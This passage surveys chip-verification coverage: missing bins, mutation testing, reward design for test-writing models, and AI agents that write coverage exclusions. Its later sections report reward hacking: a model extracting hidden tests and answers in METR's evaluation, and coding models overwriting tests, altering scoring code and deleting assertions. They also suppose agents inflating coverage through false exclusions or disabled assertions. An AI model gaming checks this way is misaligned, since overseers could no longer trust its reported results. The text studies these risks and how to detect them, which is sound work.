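Engineers also leave out situations by mistake when they write the coverage model. In *Tackling Missing Bins*, Lee, George and colleagues describe this problem in a Samsung block that manages a cache. Each cache entry has a 10-bit state, which allows 1,024 possible states. One bit might mean "latest" and another "dirty". The team sampled the state of the entry being processed and that of a neighbouring entry it affects, which gave 2,048 possible bins. Many of these states can't occur, so the engineers wrote rules to exclude them.

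A wrong rule also leaves out states that can occur. If an engineer assumes that an entry can't be dirty unless it is also the latest, that rule removes 256 of the 1,024 states. If the hardware can legitimately enter ten of them, tests may reach all ten without affecting the coverage report. Lee and colleagues call these omitted states missing bins.

Their remedy is to apply the same rules a second time, as a check. A "waiver function" takes a state and returns 0 if the state should be possible, or else the number of the rule that forbids it. The testbench uses this function to build the list of bins before simulation. During simulation, it applies the function to each state that occurs and logs an error if the state was supposed to be impossible. An engineer can see which rule was broken and when. Either the rule is wrong and the list needs another bin, or the design or testbench has a fault.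 The check slows simulation by no more than 3%.

Lee and colleagues started with 600 bins, and their tests filled 321. They report finding 36 missing bins and seven related RTL bugs. After they corrected the list and the tests, the final model had 393 bins, all filled. These numbers don't fully agree, because the overlap between the first and final lists implies only 13 additions, not 36. The seven bugs are stronger evidence that the check is useful, although the paper doesn't describe them.

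The check can reveal a missing bin only if a test reaches the state that the bin would cover. Lee and colleagues treated their final list of bins as ideal once the tests had hit every bin and no more missing ones appeared, but further tests might have revealed more. The check is also limited to the features that the coverage model samples. In Ibex, the plan recorded register addresses but not the kind of instruction, so a "clear" instruction would have looked like any other write and raised no error.

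### When a language model writes the list

A conventional generator includes every instruction in its definition, but it can't add situations that the definition leaves out. A language model can read the manual and the RTL, so it could also propose the implementation-specific cases that engineers now list by hand. There is little direct evidence on how complete such lists are.

Nadimi and colleagues showed only that the lists their models wrote were valid, and Qian and colleagues didn't score the agents' own functional bins in *DVBench*. Neither study measured what share of the important situations a generated list contains.

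*DVBench* describes an agent that never tried a packet type with only the last bit wrong. If that agent had also written the list of coverage bins, it might well have left that case out.

A more direct test would use bugs from finished projects. Researchers could give an AI model the specification, have it write a coverage model, and check whether any bin singled out the trigger of each bug. They would need to use bugs that the AI hadn't seen in training and limit the number of bins, since crossing every feature would cover nearly every bug but create more bins than any team could fill. The Ibex bug would otherwise be a good case, because the AI would have to cross two features that the published plan gives a plausible reason to keep separate.

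Another risk arises when the same AI model writes both the bins and the stimulus. Suppose it misreads Ibex's manual and concludes that all register instructions behave alike. It creates bins only for the register addresses, then writes tests that overwrite each register once. Coverage reaches 100%, though no test contains a clear instruction. The misreading has left out both the test that could trigger the bug and the bin that would have shown the test was missing. A random program generator can still produce clear instructions, because its choices don't depend on the model's reading of the manual.

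Separate authors reduce this risk if they make different mistakes. If two engineers each have a 10% chance of overlooking a case, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 1% chance that both overlook it. If one engineer does both jobs, the chance is 10%. Two copies of the same language model are probably closer to one engineer than to two, because they have the same training and are likely to misread the same sentence in the same way. If the language model also writes the reference model, it can repeat the mistake there, as in *DVBench*.

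As with generated assertions, giving an AI model the RTL can carry errors from the design into the coverage model. Ibex's faulty RTL flushed the pipeline after other writes to the protection registers, but not after clears. An AI model that used this code to decide which instructions needed a coverage bin for flushing might include the other writes and omit clears, where the bug was.

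## Rewarding the detection of planted bugs instead of coverage

Mutation testing plants faults in a design to see whether the tests detect them. It can reveal a missing bin or a weak checker even when the coverage score is 100%. Researchers have begun to reward language models during training for exposing planted faults, regardless of the coverage the models reach.

### Four outcomes for a planted fault

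Brownell's *Who's Watching the Watchmen?* describes how teams at the chip maker Analog Devices use Certitude, a commercial mutation tool. Certitude first finds the places in the RTL where it can insert a fault and adds a switch for each one. It runs every test once to identify which tests execute which faulty lines. It then switches on one fault at a time and runs the relevant tests, shortest first, until a test fails.

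The saturating adder can illustrate the possible outcomes. The example starts with the correct version, which caps any sum above 255, and uses the same nine vectors as before, with (100, 27) replacing (100, 100). Line, branch, toggle and cross coverage are still 100%. The only checker is the assertion that *y* equals *a+b* whenever *a+b* is below 256.

| Planted fault | What happens in the nine tests | Outcome |
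|---|---|---|
| Cap sums above 256 instead of 255 | No sum is 256, so no value changes | Not triggered |
| Combine *a* and *b* with a bitwise OR instead of adding | The sum is wrong three times, but the output is 255 either way | Not propagated |
| Cap at 254 instead of 255 | The output is wrong three times, but the assertion doesn't apply | Not detected |
| Cap sums below 255 instead of above | The output for (0, 0) is 255, and the assertion fails | Detected |

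A circuit that uses OR instead of addition would therefore pass all nine tests, even with a perfect reference model. The numbers 100 and 27 have no 1s in the same binary position, so OR gives their correct sum, and the cap hides the three wrong sums. The third fault reaches the output and goes undetected only because the checker is weak. Coverage can't expose either weakness, because the tests have already run these lines and they count as fully covered.

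Tools classify faults differently. Brownell counts a fault as activated once its line runs, which would put the first row of the table in the "not propagated" group. The size of this group was one of the biggest surprises for his teams, because their old metrics would typically have reported the same code as covered. He found that unpropagated faults often meant missing tests, while undetected faults meant weak or missing checkers. For sign-off, his organisation allows no unactivated or undetected faults after waivers and aims for fewer than 10% unpropagated ones.

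### Counts from a processor and a serial port

Lisherness, Lesperance and Cheng ran Certitude on two open-source designs in *Mutation Analysis with Coverage Discounting* (2013). The first, an OpenRISC processor, came with 16 test programs. The second, a UART, had a professional testbench with 75 test sequences and 846 hand-written functional bins. The tests filled 842 of those bins.

| Outcome | OpenRISC mutants | UART mutants |
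|---|---|---|
| Excluded by the tool | 844 | 309 |
| Not triggered | 1,188 | 7 |
| Not propagated | 1,267 | 106 |
| Not detected | 2,641 | 33 |
| Detected | 3,087 | 1,133 |
| Total | 9,027 | 1,588 |

On the processor, 2,641 faults changed a top-level signal without causing any test to fail, partly because the checker only searched each program's debug output for a particular value that meant "pass". This was enough for programs that checked their own results before printing that value. But a program called *dctest*, whose coverage still counted in full, printed a lot of data and checked little of it, presumably because its author expected the checker to compare all of it with the correct output.

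The researchers changed the checker to compare the whole output. This important repair raised the number of detected mutants only from 3,087 to 3,133, which they call a negligible difference. They had found the problem with a technique called coverage discounting, which compares the functional coverage of the original and mutated designs. If a mutant stops a test from filling a bin and no test fails, the bin no longer counts as covered. Discounted coverage dropped much more for *dctest* than for the other programs, which led them to the checker.

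The UART had over 99% functional coverage, and discounting removed credit from only three bins. Two concerned loopback, a mode in which the circuit receives its own transmissions. Three tests written specifically for this mode turned it on, wrote data and read data back, but didn't check that the data was correct. According to Lisherness and colleagues, these tests would have passed even if the designers had never implemented loopback.

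Some mutants survive because no test could detect them. A mutant might, for instance, change a signal only in cycles when its value doesn't matter. The tool excluded some of these mutants in advance, but Lisherness and colleagues warn that others may remain among the 5,096 processor mutants that survived. They don't know how many, so the processor's true mutation score is uncertain. With the excluded mutants left out, the score is at least 38%, and it is higher if many of the survivors are undetectable.

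### Following an error to an output

In 1996, Srinivas Devadas, Abhijit Ghosh and Kurt Keutzer proposed observability-based code coverage, a measure between code coverage and mutation testing. A simulator tags the value that a line computes. The tag represents an error that makes the value too high or too low by an unknown amount, and the simulator tracks where that error could spread. An AND gate passes the tag on if its other input is 1 and blocks it if that input is 0. A line counts as covered only if its tag reaches an output.

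This measure would have exposed the problem in the avionics study's two-gate circuit, where the second gate masked the error. It also avoids simulating a separate faulty design for every possible error. Observable MC/DC later applied the same principle to a stricter criterion.

However, the tag only stands in for a real error. In the adder, the vector (0, 100) carries a tag from the sum to the output, so the line that computes the sum counts as covered. But OR and addition give the same answer for 0 and 100, so this vector can't expose the OR fault. Lisherness and colleagues add that such measures show whether an error could reach a checker, but not whether the checker would report it. They also see no clear way to adapt these measures to functional coverage.

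### Training a model to expose mutants

*GRPO with State Mutations* (Kochar, Pinckney and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with a reward based on mutants. The model reads a description of a small hardware module and RTL that may be faulty. It writes a test plan that explains how the two differ, which inputs would reveal the difference and what the correct outputs would be. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, turns the plan into a testbench, which runs on both the correct design and the faulty one.

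In the paper's example, a register passes flags and data to the next stage of a pipeline, and the input *inv* should invert the flags. The faulty version inverts them twice, so they come out unchanged. The plan sets *inv* and one flag to 1, applies a single clock pulse and checks that the output flag is 0. That one test exposes the fault, although it would leave most of the bits in the 32-bit data paths untoggled.

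Each plan earns a reward with four parts:

*R* = *r<sub>o</sub>* + *w<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>* + *r<sub>j</sub>* + *r<sub>c</sub>*

- *r<sub>o</sub>* is 1 if the correct design passes, and 0 otherwise.
- *r<sub>m</sub>* is the share of mutants that fail, from 0 to 1. Its weight *w<sub>m</sub>* is 1 if the correct design passes, and 0 otherwise.
- *r<sub>j</sub>* is 0.8 if another language model judges the plan to be good, and 0 otherwise.
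- *r<sub>c</sub>* is 0.2 if the text contains no non-English characters, and 0 otherwise.

The weight *w<sub>m</sub>* gives no detection credit for false alarms, such as those from the faulty reference models in the *CovR* experiment. It also discourages the model from copying its expected outputs from the faulty RTL, because the correct design would then fail the test wherever the fault changed the output.

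Even so, detection supplies at most a third of the reward:

| Plan, written in English | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct design passes, every mutant fails, judge approves | 3.0 |
| Correct design passes, every mutant fails, judge disapproves | 2.2 |
| Correct design passes, no mutant fails, judge approves | 2.0 |
| Correct design fails, judge approves | 1.0 |

The judge's approval adds as much reward as exposing 80% of the mutants, so a model could earn much more reward by writing plausible plans with predictions that are safe and correct but miss the fault.

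Kochar and colleagues first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on examples written by larger models, keeping only plans that had exposed a fault. They then used the same family of reinforcement learning methods as CHORUS. These methods compare several answers, usually to the same prompt, and reinforce the better ones. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, as often happens on hard tasks, the model learns nothing. In about 30% of cases early in training, seven of the eight plans earned exactly 1 and only one earned more.

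Their solution, called state mutation, gives the model different faulty versions, or mutants, of the same design within one group, so that the rewards vary more. They also more than doubled the weight of a lone success. The drawback of state mutation is that a plan may outscore others in its group because its mutant was easier to detect. Training can then discourage a careful attempt at a subtle fault because it scored lower than a routine attempt at an obvious one. Kochar and colleagues argue that the mutants are similar enough for a meaningful comparison, and the method beat ordinary training in their tests.

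### More correct predictions, but no better aim

The final evaluation used 1,500 mutants, three for each of 500 designs. A mutant counted as detected only if the correct design passed and the mutant failed. The last column of the table is the second column divided by the first.

| Model writing the plan | Correct design passes | Mutant detected | Detected, as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
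| 7B model before training | 15.7% | 6.7% | 43% |
| After fine-tuning | 18.2% | 7.5% | 41% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 27.2% | 10.5% | 39% |
| After training with state mutation | 33.3% | 13.9% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.7% | 10.1% | 47% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 20.6% | 10.6% | 51% |

Training with state mutation doubled detection, from about 100 of the 1,500 mutants to about 209. But it also doubled the number of plans that the correct design passed, and the share of those plans that exposed the fault stayed almost the same. The model became better at predicting correct outputs but apparently no better at choosing inputs that reveal a bug, even though the faulty code was in its prompt. The additional plans may be for harder designs, in which case the model's choice of inputs did improve somewhat. The abstract's headline gain of 17.6 points is in the pass rate, while detection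 rose by 7.2 points.

The comparison with larger models also depends on which model writes the testbench. When Claude wrote both the plan and the testbench, its pass rate rose from 20.6% to 30.2%, close to the trained model's 33.3%. Kochar and colleagues don't report how many mutants these testbenches detected.

The experiment also didn't measure coverage, so it doesn't show whether coverage rose with detection. The pipeline register example suggests that the two could easily diverge, because a short test aimed at one fault can detect it with very little coverage. *CovR* measured both and found a large rise in coverage with few additional complete detections, but its model had trained on coverage. A fair comparison would train two copies of the same model, one on coverage and one on mutants, and test both on bugs that neither reward included.

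### Equivalent mutants and easy ones

Suppose someone changes the correct adder so that it outputs 255 for sums above 254 instead of sums above 255. A sum of 255 now takes the other branch, but the output is still 255. This is an equivalent mutant, which behaves exactly like the original, so no test can detect it. If a tool counts such mutants, a model in training gets no credit for correct tests.

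Kochar and colleagues filter out functionally equivalent mutants by running a million random tests on the original and the mutant, and treating the two as equivalent if their outputs never differ. This is practical, but it also removes real faults that random inputs rarely trigger. In a 32-bit version of the saturating adder, each random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering the off-by-one bug. A million tests would miss it more than 99.9% of the time, and the filter would then discard the buggy adder as equivalent to the original.

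Bugs that take many cycles to set up are at similar risk. In the paper's example of a random testbench, the reset signal is also random and changes up to twice per clock cycle, so the chance that a million cycles include even one stretch of 20 cycles without a reset is about one in a million. More than 90% of the designs in the evaluation store values between cycles, so these frequent resets may have led to the removal of many of the hardest-to-find faults. An equivalence checker, like the one Wu and colleagues used for generated assertions, avoids this mistake when it can finish the proof.

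Easy mutants can also dominate the score, as easy bins do. Brownell handles this by sorting faults into four classes and working through them in order. The first class forces a module's inputs or outputs to a constant or inverts them. If no test detects the change, a checker may be missing. The second targets reset, because many tests reset the design only once, at the start. The third changes control decisions, and the last changes individual operators and bits.

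This ordering keeps a high total from hiding a serious gap, but the subtle faults still come last. Brownell writes that undetected faults in the last class tend to involve corner cases, and that schedules often don't allow engineers to resolve them all. A reward that counts every mutant equally gives a model a similar reason to neglect these faults.

### How well planted bugs represent real ones

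Brownell answers the complaint that planted faults don't look like designers' mistakes by saying that they aren't meant to. A fault only has to change what the design does, and if the tests don't detect the change, the verification environment may have a weakness. This is convincing for diagnosis. The UART tests weren't checking the returned data, so it didn't matter whether a real designer would have broken the loopback in the same way as the mutant.

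The case for rewarding the detection of planted bugs is less convincing when detection becomes a target. A model trained on planted faults gets better at finding faults of that kind, which helps only to the extent that the same tests expose real bugs. The best evidence on how far planted and real bugs can differ comes from software. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many of the planted bugs but none of the publicly reported real bugs in the same programs, of which there were at least 50.

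Part of the difference was location, because the injection tool planted bugs along paths that a sample input already took. In three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one jump away from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In one of them, the file-type identifier *file*, all the planted bugs were that close, while reaching two real bugs required passing through at least two functions outside that code. The hardware filter based on random tests has a similar bias, since it keeps only faults that random inputs can reach. *Encarsia* instead confirmed its processor bugs with a formal tool, which at least allows it to keep faults that random inputs rarely trigger.

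Planted bugs also had a recognisable form. Many fired when part of the input matched a particular 32-bit number stored in the program. A basic fuzzer, AFL, found 15 of 861 bugs without help. When the researchers gave it a list of constants extracted from the program, it found 655, but the list did not help it find the 50 real bugs. A later injection method required three input values to satisfy an equation, but some fuzzers set two of them to 0 or 1 and solved for the third.

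The failure to find any real bugs overstates the difference. Most of those bugs needed a memory-error detector that the researchers hadn't switched on, and all 17 in the network tool *tcpdump* needed different command-line options. Some of the programs had been through years of fuzzing, so their easy bugs had already been found. This last point applies to chips too, because the bugs that matter most near tape-out are the ones months of simulation have missed. Bundt and colleagues want injection tools to place bugs further from easily reached code and give them less predictable triggers. They don't recommend giving up planted bugs, which make large comparisons practical.

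### Fresh mutants and their cost

A team can keep planted faults secret and replace them, which gives them a clear advantage over bins. Suppose each mutant of the 8-bit adder gives a wrong output for one sum, chosen at random from the 511 possible ones. The nine vectors produce only six different sums, so they would detect about 1% of these mutants. The random run of about 137,000 vectors would detect nearly all of them, although both suites reached 100% coverage. A generator has to test widely and check the results to detect many mutants it hasn't seen, and memorising the previous batch won't help much.

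Even if the individual faults are kept secret, a model could learn the patterns in a mutation tool's faults. AFL's list of constants similarly worked on hundreds of bugs because those bugs shared a pattern. Kochar and colleagues evaluated their model on new mutants, but drew them from the same 14 categories as the first level of training faults, such as swapped operators and off-by-one indices. Their results show that the training carries over to new faults of familiar types. Testing the model on bugs from real project histories would better show whether it had learned more than those types.

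The other obstacle is computing time. Measuring coverage of the OpenRISC processor takes 16 simulations, one per test. Running every test on each of the 8,183 mutants that the tool kept would take about 131,000 simulations. Tools save time by stopping at the first failure and skipping tests that never run the faulty line, but they must still run all the other tests on a mutant that goes undetected. Brownell's small system-on-chip had 44,812 possible faults in about 90,000 lines of RTL. In Kochar and colleagues' training, each step produced 128 plans, and a 405-billion-parameter model had to turn every plan into a testbench before any simulation could start.

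Drawing a small random sample of mutants for each test reduces the computation needed and varies the faults, but it makes the reward noisy. If a testbench detects 80% of all possible mutants, its score on a sample of ten will typically be off by about 13 points. Distinguishing it from a testbench that detects 85% would take several hundred mutants for each, or fewer if both are scored on the same mutants.

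## Agents that can change what is counted

A model that only writes tests can raise coverage only through those tests. But coverage is a fraction, so it also rises when the denominator shrinks. Engineers routinely remove bins from the count because no legal input can fill them. AI agents, which are language models that run tools, read the results and decide what to do next, are now taking over parts of this job.

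### Removing a bin from the count

In the saturating adder, a bin for a sum of 511 can never be filled, because two 8-bit inputs add up to at most 510. Real designs contain many such bins. *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification and Functional-Coverage Closure Methodology* (Moussa, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) traces 22,730 missing toggle bins in the graphics processor Vortex to a single line of RTL. The line makes a port of the instruction cache read-only, so the wires for writing never change. These bins made up 26.4% of the missing toggle coverage. If engineers leave such bins in the count, they can never reach 100%, and they have to look for real gaps among thousands of impossible ones.

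Suppose tests have hit 900 of 1,000 bins, so coverage is 90%. If the team excludes 80 of the 100 missed bins, coverage becomes 900/920, or 97.8%, with no new test. If all 80 are unreachable, 97.8% is the more accurate figure. If 50 are reachable, the accurate figure is 900/970, or 92.8%, but the report still shows 97.8%.

Filling one more bin would raise coverage from 90% to 90.10%, while excluding one missed bin would raise it to 90.09%. The two gains are almost equal, and the difference shrinks as coverage approaches 100%. But filling a hard bin can take days, while excluding it takes one line in a file.

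### Justifying an exclusion

An exclusion needs a reason that someone else can check. Moussa and colleagues use a script that writes every exclusion together with the file and line of RTL that makes the bin unreachable. One excluded assertion requires a reply to stay steady while it waits, but the RTL ties the "ready" signal to 1, so the reply never has to wait. Each exclusion holds for one configuration, so the script excludes synchronization between cores when the processor has a single core and restores it when there are more. Reachable bins that tests haven't hit stay in the count.

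Moussa and colleagues also check whether any test has hit an excluded bin. The first time they ran this check, it caught two faulty exclusions, one of which had been active for weeks. Samsung's check for missing bins works similarly. But neither check can expose a wrong exclusion until some test reaches the bin. Excluding a bin that tests have already hit lowers coverage slightly, so an agent trying to raise its score would exclude only bins that no test has hit, and those exclusions would all pass.

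An engineer can also use a formal analysis tool to try to prove that the situation a bin describes never occurs. If the tool finds a proof, excluding the bin is sound under the tool's assumptions. If it finds an input sequence that fills the bin, the engineer has a new test. Often it finds neither. Mohan (2026), in *Specification-Grounded Adaptive Triage and Formal Invariant Exclusion Synthesis*, notes that such tools can be inconclusive on deep data paths and memories, and can run out of time on large designs.

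A proof that a coverage bin is unreachable holds only under its assumptions. The proofs for the CHERIoT-Ibex processor assumed that it never enters debug mode, and under that assumption a tool would prove every debug-mode bin unreachable. An agent that can add assumptions could therefore get a valid proof to justify excluding almost any bin.

Sometimes a bin is unreachable because the engineers defined it badly. Vortex's coverage model had a bin for bank conflicts, in which two requests need the same memory bank in the same cycle. Even programs written to cause conflicts never filled it, because Moussa and colleagues had defined it using accepted requests, and the hardware accepts only one per bank per cycle. Excluding the bin would have been logically sound, but bank conflicts, which do occur, would no longer have been counted. They redefined the bin using offered requests, and tests then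 hit it 169 times.

### What current agents may edit

When an agent runs the whole loop, it writes the tests, reads the coverage report and decides what to do about the bins it missed. Published systems differ mainly in that last step. *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design* (Vedantam, 2026) describes a small agent that writes tests for one missed bin at a time. *Understanding Inference-Time Token Allocation and Coverage Limits in Agentic Hardware Verification* (Patel, Chhabria and Arora, 2026) presents CovAgent, which also reports why bins are still uncovered. Mohan, who works at Google, built ARGUS, which writes the exclusion files too.

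Tool makers are also selling agents. *Siemens unveils agentic AI toolkit for chip verification* (Salivio, 2026) reported the launch of the Questa One Agentic Toolkit in February. Cadence says its ChipStack AI Super Agent is in early deployment at Altera, NVIDIA, Qualcomm and Tenstorrent, and I-Connect007 describes a more autonomous version.

| System | What the agent can change | Who decides about bins it can't fill |
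|---|---|---|
| Vedantam's agent | Tests | An engineer, who gets a list of them after eight attempts |
| CovAgent, from Patel and colleagues | Tests and a proposed exclusion list | An engineer, who reviews the list |
| *CovR* | Tests, and when to stop improving them | A language model decides to stop, but the bins stay in the count |
| ARGUS, from Mohan | Tests and exclusion files | The tool, with no human approver named |
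| Questa One, from Siemens | Whatever the customer's rules allow | People, at decision points the customer can configure |
| ChipStack, as described by I-Connect007 | RTL, verification plans and simulation work | Engineers "supervising outcomes" |

The descriptions of the two commercial tools don't specify whether an agent may edit exclusions. Altera calls its use of ChipStack "engineer-in-the-loop", which could mean anything from approving each exclusion to only reading the final percentage. An agent that also writes the verification plan wouldn't need exclusions to shrink the count, because it could leave a feature out of the plan.

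Vedantam's agent is the most restricted. It raised coverage of three small designs from 91.7%, 88.9% and 67.4% to 100% in all 12 logged runs, and it takes the figure from the simulation's report instead of the model's account. But the model is not fully separated from the measurement, because the test it generates contains the command that exports the report, so the model's code runs alongside the code that counts coverage. CovAgent forbids tests from forcing internal signals, a technique that could fill coverage bins no real input can reach.

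### When an agent can't reach a bin

*CovR* includes a language model called the Curator, which tracks earlier attempts and sends an exit signal when it classifies the remaining states as unreachable. The paper describes no formal proof that the states are unreachable and doesn't report how often the Curator is right. A mistake does limited damage because it only ends the search early, and the gap stays visible in the coverage score. If the signal also added the bins for those states to an exclusion file, a mistake would raise the score and hide the gap.

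Patel and colleagues provide some evidence of how often such a judgement could be wrong. They ran CovAgent on 19 designs, and a verification expert examined every remaining coverage hole. Fewer than 7% were unreachable by practical tests, mostly because signals were tied to constants or the code was dead or purely defensive. More than 90% were reachable, but the agent had failed to write the necessary tests. To test an Ethernet controller, for instance, it needed to simulate the devices on the other side of the connection. The agent often diagnosed the problem correctly but couldn't implement the solution.

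With these shares, only about seven of the 100 missed bins in the 1,000-bin example would be unreachable, and the accurate coverage would be 90.6%. An agent that assumed every bin it missed was unreachable would be wrong about more than nine in ten of them.

The result also depends on the model. On a controller for CAN, a bus used in cars, coverage fell by 29.9 percentage points when Patel and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The bins lost in the switch were reachable, since the larger model had reached them. CovAgent can label a missed bin "needs more effort", which is a useful safeguard, but Patel and colleagues don't report how often the expert disagreed with the agent's labels.

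On ARGUS's five main designs, testing left 21,071 coverage points unfilled, and ARGUS excluded all of them as unreachable. On one part of an AI accelerator, tests covered 65.42% of the 7,970 points, and excluding the other 2,756 raised the figure to 100%. Many of these exclusions look sound. For example, the design has a 16-bit address for a memory with only 128 rows, which needs seven bits, so the upper nine bits never change.

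Mohan reports auditing all 21,071 exclusions and finding no reachable point among them. But this was his own audit, and some of the entries are questionable. On OpenTitan's serial port, ARGUS excluded changes in the upper 12 bits of a 24-bit timeout counter. If the counter starts from zero and increases by one per tick, the lowest of those bits changes after 4,096 ticks and the highest after about 8.4 million. Unless something else in the design limits the count, a long enough test could fill these bins, so they don't meet Mohan's own definition of unreachable, which requires that no legal input sequence can fill the bin. For another 493 exclusions, the paper gives no reason beyond "misc".

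Other exclusions are right only for the version tested. In OpenTitan's AES block, ARGUS excluded 4,016 points because masking was off. Masking defends against attackers who try to infer the encryption key from measurements such as power use. The count for a chip built with masking on would have to include all of those points.

The gap between CovAgent's 7% and ARGUS's 100% makes an independent check worthwhile, though it could reflect differences between the designs rather than mistakes by ARGUS. If a formal tool examined a random sample of 300 exclusions and proved them all sound, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the full list were wrong.

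### Agents that exploit their scores

How much this matters depends on whether agents take such shortcuts when they are available, and in other technical work some do. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

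METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the evaluation or used strategies that the task disallowed. In some attempts the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

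| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Discarding the attempts is the closest parallel to excluding bins. It made the estimate more than six times as high without any additional successes, and it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and adds that prompts and task wording can also influence how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges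 instances of cheating in its own documentation.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) summarises earlier findings that trained coding models have overwritten tests, altered scoring code and deleted assertions to get passing scores. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that an audit by a language model, with human checks, found exploits in 22% of the task environments it examined. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used test of AI agents, 47 of 89 environments had at least one exploit, and blocking one could leave others open.

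*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies this behaviour under controlled conditions. It gives agents multi-step tasks with real tools, recomputes the results itself, and logs attempts to exploit the scoring without giving credit for them. These exploits include skipping required verification steps, faking evidence that a step is complete, and optimizing a reported figure instead of the real objective. The rules that detect exploits have a false-positive rate of 6% and may miss new strategies. Coverage results could be recomputed in the same way, with a separate program rerunning the agent's tests against the original list of bins, which the agent couldn't edit.

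There appears to be no published case of an agent gaming exclusions, or otherwise tampering with the count, in chip coverage closure. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because most of the research agents described here couldn't apply their own exclusions, the commercial tools are new, and companies have little reason to publish such failures.

Engineers can do something similar without AI. While setting up their Vortex tests, Moussa and colleagues disabled two assertions that kept failing so that the simulation could run. Months later they restored the assertions and found a real bug, which left the reset signal unknown for the first clock cycle. After they fixed it, branch coverage fell from 95.1% to 94.5%, although something else had also changed between the two measurements. Parts of the design had been running their normal code during the faulty cycle, and the simulator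 had counted that code as covered. An agent told to produce a clean run with high coverage could also disable failing assertions, and in this case that would have lowered the failure count and kept the higher coverage score.

### How closure compares with automated research

AI companies also want agents to do research, including on AI itself. In that work, as in coverage closure, the score is cheap to compute, the agent iterates many times, and the true result is slow and expensive to obtain. One of Vedantam's slower runs made seven calls to the model and cost about $0.50, while finding out whether the design works may take months and a manufactured chip. A research agent can likewise run a benchmark many times before anyone tries to reproduce its finding, so both kinds of agent get plenty of feedback on the score but almost none on the true result.

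Coverage closure is less open-ended than research. The design is fixed while the agent tests it, and a specification usually defines what the design should do. An exclusion is a precise claim that a single input sequence can refute and a formal tool can sometimes prove. A research agent may choose its own question, data and measure of success, and if it discards an experiment as uninformative, that decision can rarely be proved right or wrong. A coverage agent's mistakes are also less likely to carry over into later models, because it does not help build its own successor, as an agent doing AI research might.

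The difference also affects how easily people can catch an agent that games its score. METR warns that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection, and that ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. A chip team can check an exclusion without knowing the model's intentions. The tests, bins and exclusions are files, so a reviewer can compare them with the originals and see that coverage was 90% before the exclusions and 97.8% after.
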